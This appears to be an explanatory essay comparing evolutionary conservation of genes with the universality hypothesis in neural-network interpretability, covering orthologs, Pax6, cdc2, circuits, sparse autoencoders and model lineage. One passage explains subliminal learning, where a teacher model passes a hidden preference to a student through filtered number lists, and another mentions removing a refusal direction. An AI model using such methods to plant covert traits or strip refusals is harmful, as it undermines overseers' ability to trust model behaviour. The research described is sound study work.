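# Evolutionary conservation across species and universality across neural networks: how far findings transfer, and what that does to the pace of understanding

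## What it means for a finding to carry over from one species or one model to another

Evolutionary conservation is the persistence of genes, body structures and their functions in descendant species. Because of it, biologists can learn a good deal about human cells from yeast, flies and mice. Universality is the hypothesis that artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, form analogous internal parts even when trained separately, so that what a researcher learns about one network would apply to others. Biologists have established conservation for a great many genes, while universality is still a conjecture with partial support.

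Conservation and universality both affect how much work researchers must repeat for each new species or model. For example, a laboratory may have worked out what a gene does in yeast, or a team in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, may have traced how one language model completes a repeated name. Researchers then need to know how much of that work to redo for the human gene or for next year's model. Transfer means applying a finding from one species or model to another, and the transfer rate is the share of findings from one system that hold when tested in another. If the rate is near one, researchers need to do little more than check earlier findings in each new system, but if it is near zero, they start from nothing every time.

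Gene swaps between mammals and yeast sometimes work and sometimes fail. Yeast cells without their RAS genes cannot germinate, but *From beer to breadboards* reports that in 1985 Kataoka and colleagues made up for the loss with a RAS gene that was part mammalian and part yeast. Yet over half of the human genes that one research group has tried in yeast cannot replace their yeast counterparts. That group's review, *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, cautions against reading too much into the failures, because two genes can do similar work in their own cells and still not be interchangeable after evolving separately for a long time. A gene swap is therefore a strict test, and a finding may hold in both species even when the swap fails.

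### Genes, orthologs and paralogs

A gene, the basic unit of inheritance, is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Some genes are instructions for making proteins, the molecules that build cells and tissues and keep the body working. Many others help control other genes, as MedlinePlus' *What is a gene?* explains. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Gene*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

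Two genes are homologous if they descend from one ancestral gene. Biologists also call body parts homologous, such as the human arm and the wing of a bat. Homologous genes may do different things, because homology refers only to ancestry. Sarton-Lohéac, Romashchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Evolutionary Histories with Hierarchical Orthologous Groups*, sort homologous genes by the event that separated them. Orthologs began to diverge when one species split into two, and paralogs when a duplication left two copies of a gene in one genome.

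In their example, the common ancestor of dogs and humans carried a single copy of a gene. The dog and human genes descended from it are orthologs. If the gene was duplicated in the human line after the split, the two human copies are paralogs of each other, and both are orthologs of the one dog gene. If the duplication instead happened in the common ancestor, each species inherited copies A and B. Dog A and human A are then orthologs, but dog A and human B are paralogs, even though they are in different species, because they separated at the duplication, before the species split. Anyone who mistakes dog A and human B for orthologs will apply a finding about dog A to the wrong human gene.

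A conserved gene is one that has persisted, little changed, in the descendants of a distant ancestor. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that break a gene the organism needs, so a gene's long persistence suggests that it matters. The RNA parts of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, are an extreme case, found in every domain of life. Biologists also use shared ancestry to predict shared function. The ortholog–function hypothesis states that orthologs, which are genes in different species descended from the same gene in a common ancestor, have identical or similar functions even in species that have drifted far apart. The hypothesis can fail for a given gene, but it gives biologists a reason to expect a finding to carry over before they have tested whether it does.

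### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With weights of 0.5 and −3, a neuron that receives 4 and 1 gets a total of −1 and outputs 0. If it receives 4 and 0, it outputs 2. The weights stay fixed after training, while the outputs, or activations, depend on the input.

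Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve the network's answers. The seed is that random starting point. Training one design from two different seeds produces two separate copies, and neuron 12 in one may be unrelated to neuron 12 in the other, even if the copies behave alike. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, for instance on medical questions. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so we should expect some similarity between the two.

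The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in their survey of the field. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

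$h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms on the right. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a small network that processes each token separately. $\mathrm{Attn}$ moves information between tokens and consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Because each part only adds to a running total, a researcher can separate each part's contribution.

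A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. One much-studied circuit in language models, the induction head circuit, uses two attention heads. Given the text "Ada Byron wrote to Babbage. Ada", one head records at each token which token came before it. At the final "Ada", the other head uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada", and makes "Byron" the likely next word.

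A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If $\phi$ is the direction and $h(x)$ is the network's activations for input $x$, then $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal. Adding it to a language model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse a request, and removing it makes the model less likely to. Barez and colleagues require two kinds of evidence before they call something a feature. Its activation must predict the concept, and changing the activation must change the model's behaviour to match. They add that a direction that passes both tests may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept. Failing to find the same direction in a second model therefore does not show that the second model lacks the concept.

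A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it an unreliable place to look for a feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to car windows above wheels, and in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as dogs and cars do not appear together. Barez and colleagues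 class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can also come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. An encoder $E$ turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z = E(h)$, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Training minimises

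$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises large or numerous entries in $z$, and the number $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $h$ has 1,000 numbers, $z$ might have 16,000, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Researchers then read the inputs that switch an entry on and try to say what it stands for. An ordinary SAE gives a dictionary for one place in one model. A crosscoder is an SAE that researchers train on two or more models at once, so that the models have a dictionary in common.

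### The universality claim of 2020

*Zoom In*, by Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI, appeared in the online machine-learning journal Distill in March 2020. It was the opening essay of a project on circuits, which Distill introduced as an attempt to go through a single network, InceptionV1, one neuron at a time. The network has roughly 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* made three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and can be studied rigorously. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which can be studied just as rigorously. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

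Olah and colleagues called all of this speculative. They took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

Their argument for universality began with the undisputed fact that the first layer of an image network trained on natural photographs will contain Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. If later layers also hold meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising to find the same ones in different networks, and if the features match, it would be natural for the connections between them to match too. This reasoning makes universality plausible, but the observations supporting it were more limited and mainly concerned two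 families of neurons.

Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries, which in InceptionV1 have a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together the neurons cover the full circle. High-low frequency detectors, an odder find, respond where fine texture lies on one side and smooth, blurry image on the other, as often happens at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues showed both kinds of neuron in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image-recognition networks with different designs. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the usual ImageNet.

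"Zoom In" fairly calls its evidence that the same features form in different networks "anecdotal". It gives seven separate arguments for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The researchers tested them on artificial curves and rotated photographs, for example, and also built a curve detector by setting weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit. It behaved much like the original. For the other networks, the essay has little evidence beyond a visible resemblance between features, which can mislead. It notes that a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would be active on many of the same pictures, even though they are importantly different features. For that reason, it does not treat earlier reports of highly correlated neurons in different networks as decisive.

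According to "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020), showing that features are universal would require researchers to characterise several features closely and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form across many models. Showing that circuits are universal would also require finding matching features over several layers of several models and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

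Part of that evidence came from the same project in January 2021. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reported the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, as in InceptionV1. To examine how the detectors arise, the study used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of connection weights into a few additive components. The two components in InceptionV1 were a group of earlier neurons that responds to fine texture in general and another that responds to coarse texture. The fine-texture group excites each detector on one side of its window and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse-texture group does the reverse. The study found the same two components, in the same near-symmetrical arrangement, in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

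So the weights match for this one feature, over a short section of each network. The comparison covers only image networks and leaves out their later layers, where features represent objects. For AlexNet trained on Places365, the study gives only a few candidate detectors.

Olah and colleagues also wrote that discovering a feature in artificial networks first and then finding it in a brain would be "extremely strong evidence", and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate, for each neuron, a set of images that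 differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the target neurons responded at about 75% of their response to their single best image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

Many of the neurons divide their field of view in two. One side responds to a fixed pattern, and the other to a texture, wherever the texture lies. In 76.5% of the neurons in this part of the analysis, the texture side preferred finer detail than the fixed side. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and they suggest that both detect the boundaries of objects.

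A mouse and an image network have no common ancestor, so biologists would call a likeness between them convergence rather than homology. Convergence is likeness that arises independently because different systems met similar demands. The mouse result supports universality better than anything in the 2020 essay, particularly because the method did not assume what the neurons would prefer. The match is imperfect, since the 2020 essay did not describe a texture side that tolerates shifts. The mouse study also used an artificial network as its instrument, though it checked the predictions on living cells. The wider correspondence between artificial and biological networks is still in dispute, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges. The finding concerns early vision, where the case for universality was already strongest, and has little bearing on whether two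 language models share a circuit.

### If universality failed

Olah and colleagues, who had introduced circuits research as a kind of cell biology for neural networks, used a thought experiment to explain what was at stake. If the cells of every species had completely different proteins and organelles (the working compartments inside a cell), would anybody study cells in general, or would biologists keep to a few important species? Similarly, they argued, if every animal had an anatomy unrelated to every other's, people would probably study only humans and a couple of domestic animals.

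They then described three possible futures for their field, depending on how far universality holds. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new network's parts in it. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society, and hope that those models stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

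Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, find better support for weak universality, the idea that models share general solutions, than for strong universality, the idea that their internal representations converge. They warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive if universality proved false, but they did not say the same of their other two claims. Without meaningful features, or without circuits that a person can understand, there would be nothing to study. Universality affects only how widely the results apply. A claim about a circuit is about one network, and a researcher can test it there by predicting what an edit to the weights will change and then making the edit. Similarly, doctors would still want to know where the human heart is even if other species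 had unrelated anatomies.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wrote that universality "changes the value of studying a single model", because each universal feature gives researchers a starting point for understanding models that do not exist yet. *Zoom In* drew on thousands of hours of work on individual neurons. If its results apply only to InceptionV1, that is a lot of work to spend on a network that hardly anybody now needs to understand. The prospects for theory also depend on universality. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that behaviour common to many networks should depend mainly on what those networks share, and should therefore allow a simpler description than any one network does.

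Olah and colleagues may have been too relaxed about the possibility that universality fails. In earlier work, small networks seemed to learn different circuits for the same task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains why this would be a problem. If small networks can solve one task with circuits that have nothing in common, a large language model may contain many such circuits for that task at the same time. Finding simple circuits in it could then be combinatorially hard, and the search for general principles "may be doomed". Each large model would be harder to understand on its own, so studying only a few important models would help much less than the 2020 essay supposed. However, the 2025 paper found that the representations did have a common geometry across the small networks it examined.

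## Likeness by inheritance and likeness by independent convergence

Knowing whether two species or two networks are alike by inheritance or by convergence helps to predict what a third will contain.

McCune and Schimenti (2012) point out in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* that researchers who study liver function have to work on a vertebrate, because only vertebrates have livers. Much of the machinery that switches genes on and off is far older. To the extent that all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) have kept it, results from fruit flies also apply to yeast and people. This reasoning relies mainly on a family tree. If mice and trout share a trait because their common ancestor had it, a biologist can expect to find it in frogs before examining one, because frogs descend from that ancestor too. Lineages can lose traits,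 so the prediction will sometimes be wrong, and it is safer for close relatives than for distant ones.

Wings, by contrast, evolved separately in birds, bats and insects. A biologist could not infer from the evolutionary tree that bats have wings, since their nearest relatives cannot fly. To predict wings, the biologist would have to know what wings are good for and which animals have both the need and a suitable body. Organs can also be alike through both inheritance and convergence. McCune and Schimenti note that the wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. Someone who knows the bones of a bird's wing can therefore recognize the corresponding bones in a bat's, but should not assume that other features, such as feathers, are shared.

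Shared ancestry also affects convergence. When two lineages evolve the same trait separately, they may use the same gene or different ones. Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, estimated from published studies how often the gene is the same. The average probability was 0.32 in studies that mapped a trait to places in the genome and 0.55 in studies that tested candidate genes. Researchers tend to pick candidates they already suspect, which probably inflates the higher figure. The probability fell from about 0.8 for lineages with the most recent common ancestors to between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with the oldest. Close relatives start out with much the same genes, so they are more likely to use the same gene when they face the same selection pressure. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history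 on adaptation* also found fewer reports of convergence between distant relatives, though the number of reports partly depends on which species biologists choose to compare.

### Eyes and the gene they share

In the 1990s geneticists found that *eyeless*, a gene flies need to grow normal eyes, has orthologs in mice and humans, where mutations also damage the eyes. The mammalian gene is called *Pax6*, and in two important regions of the protein, the fly and mammalian versions are 94% and 90% identical. By contrast, a much-cited 1977 study had concluded that light-sensing cells evolved essentially from scratch 40 to 65 times, according to *The new biology*, which suggested that research on fly eyes would reveal little about human eyes.

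Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, tested whether *eyeless* could start an eye where flies do not normally have one. They crossed two lines of flies. One made GAL4, a yeast protein that switches on genes, in the larval tissues that become wings, legs and antennae. The other carried a copy of *eyeless* that GAL4 would switch on. The offspring grew eyes on their wings, antennae and all six legs, and at 25°C every one of them had extra eyes. One wing carried an eye with about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. Halder and colleagues did not know whether the flies could see with the extra eyes.

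They then put the mouse gene into flies in the same way. Extra eyes grew again, and they were fly eyes, with facets. The mouse gene had started the process, but everything about the resulting eyes came from the fly.

Results like these made a single original eye seem plausible. However, *Deep Diversity*, a review of animal visual systems, points out that separate lineages could also have recruited the same genes independently. McCune and Schimenti think this happened in squid and vertebrates. Both have camera eyes, with a lens in front of a retina, but their last common ancestor had *Pax6* and no camera eye. Biologists call it deep homology when structures evolve separately but use genes or cell types that both lineages inherited.

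A biologist who knows about *Pax6* in mice can therefore predict that squid have the gene, and perhaps that it has something to do with their eyes, but has no grounds for predicting how the squid's retina is arranged. Even the gene's role is less predictable than its presence. *Regulation of Eye Determination and Regionalization in the Spider Parasteatoda tepidariorum* found neither of the spider's two *Pax6* genes active in its developing eyes. Mikula Mrstakova and Kozmik (2024), in *Genetic analysis of medaka fish illuminates conserved and divergent roles of Pax6*, disabled one *Pax6* gene in medaka, a small fish. The fish grew no lens, as happens in mice without *Pax6*, but the cells that give rise to the retina could still develop into most of the usual retinal cell types.

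### Networks without a common ancestor

Two networks that start from different random seeds share no inherited weights, so any likeness inside them is convergence. Olah compared this to convergent evolution in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a blog post he labelled a rough note and warned he might not stand by after more thought. He wrote that in both evolution and training, an optimisation process reaches the same result several times independently, as when dolphins and bats each evolved echolocation.

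Olah added a caveat that deserves more weight than his note gives it. The well-known cases of convergence concern abilities, such as flight. Two image networks that both form curve detectors are alike internally, which is closer to two species evolving the same chemical. If they also form the same circuit, that is more like the same mutation arising repeatedly. The figures from Conte and colleagues suggest how demanding this standard is. Distant lineages probably reuse the same gene less than half the time, even though they inherited many of the same genes. But engineers give separate networks much the same layers, the same task and often the same text, so their training conditions are far more alike than the habitats of two species. I would not use the biological figures to guess the rate for networks.

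 The rate has to come from comparing networks.

When a likeness comes from convergence, a researcher also has to know which demand produced it. For example, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers the induction head a promising candidate for a part that recurs across models, partly because looking up earlier tokens clearly helps a model predict the next one. If nobody can name such a use for a circuit, there is less reason to expect it in a new model.

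### Family trees of models

Many models do have ancestors. Ritch (2026) notes in *Spanner* that most openly published language models are modified versions of other models. Developers fine-tune a model, average the weights of two models, or cut out layers. Many name the parent when they upload the result to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but the site does not verify the claim.

Ritch's method, Spanner, measures kinship from the weights alone. Comparing weights one by one would not work, because reordering the neurons of a network changes the weights but not what the network computes. Ritch instead calculates several matrices for each layer that such reordering leaves unchanged, and expresses them in terms of tokens that both models' vocabularies contain. The distance between models $A$ and $B$ is then an angle:

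$$D(A,B)=\arccos\frac{\langle P_A,P_B\rangle}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}$$

$P_A$ is the projection onto the space that $A$'s layers span, $r_A$ is the dimension of that space, and the angle brackets measure overlap. Identical models have distance 0, and models with nothing in common have distance $\pi/2$, about 1.571. Removing 4 of a model's 28 layers should give a distance of $\arccos\sqrt{24/28}$, or 0.388, which is the value Ritch measured.

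PhyloLM, an earlier method, builds family trees from models' responses to the same prompts. Ritch ran both methods on pairs of models whose history was known. The two methods use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Relationship | Spanner, from weights (median) | PhyloLM, from outputs (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its fine-tuned version | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Model and the same model after much further training on text | 1.441 | 0.430 |
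| Student and the teacher whose outputs it learned from | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from one laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Unrelated models from one laboratory look related when compared by their outputs, but their weights show no relationship. On a second set of models, Spanner recovered 35 of 49 known families and PhyloLM recovered 20.

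Weights quickly lose the traces of a shared starting point, though. Ritch followed two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that began from identical weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between their weights was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, close to the value for unrelated models. A large distance therefore does not rule out a common starting point.

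Spanner also cannot determine which of two relatives is the parent. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer this from the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, makes a model assign higher probability to the correct answers, and its children keep most of that gain. A child should therefore beat its true parent only on the task it was trained on last, and roughly match it on the others. On 25 small trees that they built themselves, they identified the right parent 74% of the time when they could test with the actual training examples. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time on most of these trees. The method requires a list of every task used in the tree, which an outsider will often lack.

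### What a descendant keeps

Knowing which model another was trained from is useful only if the two still work in much the same way. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers make them from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They use either reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts succeed, or distillation, which here means training the base model on a stronger model's worked solutions.

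*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small SAE to sort the sentences of each reasoning model into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, it finds a vector that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its activations. It then builds a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have had most of the machinery for reasoning.

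The base model Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its descendant trained by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, and the hybrid for that descendant scored 95.5%. Its distilled descendant scored 97.6%, but the hybrid for that one scored only 78.4%. Over three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between base model and descendant for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% for the four distilled ones. The two base models tested with random vectors did worse than they did with no vectors.

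Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The first claim is well supported, at least for mathematics, but the second is less secure because, as they acknowledge, a hybrid can also fail when the researchers have not found the right vectors. Still, a finding about a base model seems more likely to hold in a descendant trained by reinforcement learning than in a distilled one, although both inherited the same weights.

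Relatives can also pass on traits in a way that strangers mostly cannot. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, closely followed their procedure:

1. Take a model and give a copy of it, the teacher, a preference for some animal, such as owls, for example by an instruction.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything but positive integers below 1,000 in the requested format.
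3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 30,000 of these lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names owls far more often than before. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues saw this when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

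Cloud and colleagues explained it by the common starting point, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\theta+\delta$ the teacher's, with $\delta$ small. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta$. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and $\delta$ is

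$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta)=\eta\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student that started from different weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Hadley and Gultepe add that the preference probably passes from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights, not through any meaningful link between owls and numbers. When they added random noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. If meaningful links had carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the effect.

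Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student that started from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they trained only the attention weights. A control student trained on the base model's own answers stayed at 26.6%.

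The transfer does not require a shared base, though in the original number experiment it is much stronger between related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran that experiment on many pairs of small models and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control. In Pythia models this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, 47% when they shared only their starting weights, and 19% when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. Among the runs that passed, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3, 6.0 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. In OLMo, another model family, students from the same model as the teacher again did best, but sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage. When students learned from the teacher's full list of next-token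 probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, those from the same model had no consistent lead.

### Learning from outputs and gene transfer

Bacteria can pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer, so a gene's history can differ from that of the species carrying it. Ritch compares this with merging and splicing models, and concludes that "LLM lineages are not trees." The comparison fits in this case because the weights themselves move from one model to another.

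A distilled model acquires something from outside its own line, as an organism does in horizontal gene transfer. But a transferred gene arrives as a sequence that biologists can recognise in the new host, while a distilled student receives only its teacher's outputs and has to form its own weights to reproduce them. Ritch found the students' weights no closer to their teachers' than to an unrelated model's. The student may have ended up with the teacher's circuit or with a different one that gives similar answers, and we can't tell which from its ancestry.

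Training on text written by other models makes inheritance harder to distinguish from convergence. Two models with unrelated weights may both have learned from text that a third model wrote. If they share a circuit, that text may be part of the reason, so the match is weaker evidence for universality than one between models that learned from separate sources.

### Choosing the next model to test

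Trott argues that interpretability has no agreed principle for deciding which other models a finding should extend to. Shared descent provides part of such a principle, and the right choice of models depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

A researcher who wants to reuse a finding should start with the closest descendants of the model it came from, and check that they are descendants. Ritch found eight models on Hugging Face that were listed as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B but had weights much closer to its base version, at a distance of about 0.004, compared with 0.287 from the listed parent. The researcher should expect to redo more of the work if the descendant is a distilled reasoning model.

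To test whether a circuit is universal, it is better to look for it in a model from another laboratory, with its own starting weights and different training text, than in a close relative. Five fine-tuned versions of one model count for little more than one observation, so Ritch calculates margins of error using whole lineages of models, rather than single pairs, as the unit. Labels such as "different seed" also need checking. Tang and colleagues discovered that a published set of Pythia models, meant to differ in their starting weights, had all started from the same ones, and they had to train two new models themselves.

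If the finding holds in an unrelated model, the researcher still has to work out which demand produced it. Trott lists the design, the training data and the starting weights as factors that could matter. Changing one at a time would help separate them. If a circuit still appears with a new seed but not when the training text changes, it probably depends on something in the text, and the next model to test is one trained on similar text.

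## How biologists carry a gene's function from yeast to humans

To find out what a human gene does, biologists usually start with what is already known about related genes. They compare the gene's sequence with others, separate its orthologs from its paralogs, and copy a description of the function from the related genes to the human one. They can then test the inference by putting the human gene into another species, but few inferred functions are tested this way.

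### Finding the counterpart

The first step is to compare protein sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. A program lines up two strings, leaves gaps where one protein has a stretch that the other lacks, and counts the positions that match. If 96 of 300 positions match, the identity is 32%, about the average for yeast proteins and their human orthologs. The output is a list of probable homologs, and distant relatives are the most likely to be missing. Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012), in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture*, note that at 10–20% identity it is hard to tell whether two proteins are related at all, let alone whether they are orthologs.

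The second step is to sort the list, most simply by looking for best matches in both directions. A program finds the human protein most similar to a given yeast protein, then searches all yeast proteins for the one most similar to that human protein. If the second search returns the original yeast protein, the two count as orthologs.

This method finds at most one partner per gene, although humans often have several copies where yeast has one. Programs such as InParanoid therefore add the close duplicates and report whole groups. In *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence*, Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) used InParanoid to find 2,073 groups containing 2,424 yeast proteins and 3,690 human proteins.

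Gene loss causes a worse error. Suppose again that dogs and humans both inherited copies A and B of a gene, but dogs later lost B and humans lost A. Dog A and human B are now each other's best match even though they are paralogs, and the two sequences alone don't show this. Researchers can detect the error by building a gene tree. They collect the family's genes from many species, work out the most likely branching order, and label each fork as a split between species or a duplication. If cats kept both copies, the tree will place dog A beside cat A and human B beside cat B, which shows that dogs and humans each lost a different copy.

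Trees can also be wrong when the sequences contain too little information about the order of branching, and a misplaced branch can look like a duplication that never happened. The number of human genes found to have a yeast ortholog also depends on the method and data. *From beer to breadboards* gives 2,696, while *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* gives 3,942.

### Copying the label

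Biologists need a standard way to record a gene's function before they can copy it to another gene. Most use the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary of about 40,000 terms that Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. An annotation links one term to one gene and records the evidence for that link. Some terms name a molecular function, such as attaching a phosphate group to a protein. Others name the part of the cell where the gene's product works, or the larger biological process it contributes to.

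A gene often keeps the same molecular function across species even when the process it contributes to differs. For example, yeast uses certain conserved genes to build its cell wall, and humans use their counterparts to form blood vessels. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* argues that the molecular function of such genes need not have changed, because evolution can reuse them in a different process.

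The crudest way to transfer a functional label from one gene to another is to copy it whenever their sequences are similar enough. This treats each pair of genes in isolation, and a mistaken label can spread from gene to gene. Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, used a more careful method called PAN-GO. Trained biologists mark every experimentally demonstrated function on the evolutionary tree of a whole gene family and look for the simplest history of gains and losses that would explain the pattern. They then assign each human gene the functions its ancestors gained and did not lose.

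One of their examples is a family of enzymes that activate ubiquitin and similar small proteins, which cells attach to other proteins as tags. Ten human genes belong to this family. Experiments in mice and budding yeast showed that the enzyme encoded by *ATG7* activates a tag called Atg8. The biologists placed the origin of this function in an ancestor older than all living eukaryotes, so human *ATG7* inherits it. The human gene *UBA7* descends from a gene that activated ubiquitin, but it activates a different tag, ISG15. The model records the loss of the old function and the gain of the new one on that branch, so *UBA7* does not receive the ubiquitin label. Methods that look for one function shared by the whole family gave none of these ten genes a label.

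PAN-GO can still miss a change in function that nobody has tested for. How specific its labels are also depends on how finely the vocabulary divides up functions. For example, eighteen human genes in one family inherit the label for processing foreign chemicals from an ancestor that lived over a billion years ago. The label is correct, but members of the family have since specialised in different chemicals. Feuermann and colleagues estimate the reliability of their newly added human annotations at 90–97%.

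### The cell-division gene *cdc2*

Fission yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, is a rod-shaped fungus that grows longer and then divides in the middle. Cells with a defective *cdc2* gene keep growing but cannot divide. Paul Nurse studied these mutants and found that a cell needs the gene both before it copies its DNA and before mitosis, when it separates the copies. *Models in biology* recounts that his group identified the protein as a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and found another gene, *wee1*, that inhibits this kinase. Cells without *wee1* enter mitosis while still small.

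Bakers and brewers use budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Its gene *CDC28* has a similar role to *cdc2*, and Nurse's laboratory found that it could rescue fission yeast with a defective *cdc2*. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, then tried human genes. According to *An Ancient Yeast for Young Geneticists*, a primer on fission yeast, they used a mutant whose Cdc2 protein fails at high temperature. They put a large collection of human DNA copies into the mutant cells, so that different cells received different human genes, and selected the cells that could divide again. Those cells had to be carrying something that could replace *cdc2*. Lee and Nurse sequenced the human gene responsible, now called *CDK1*, and found that its protein closely resembled yeast Cdc2.

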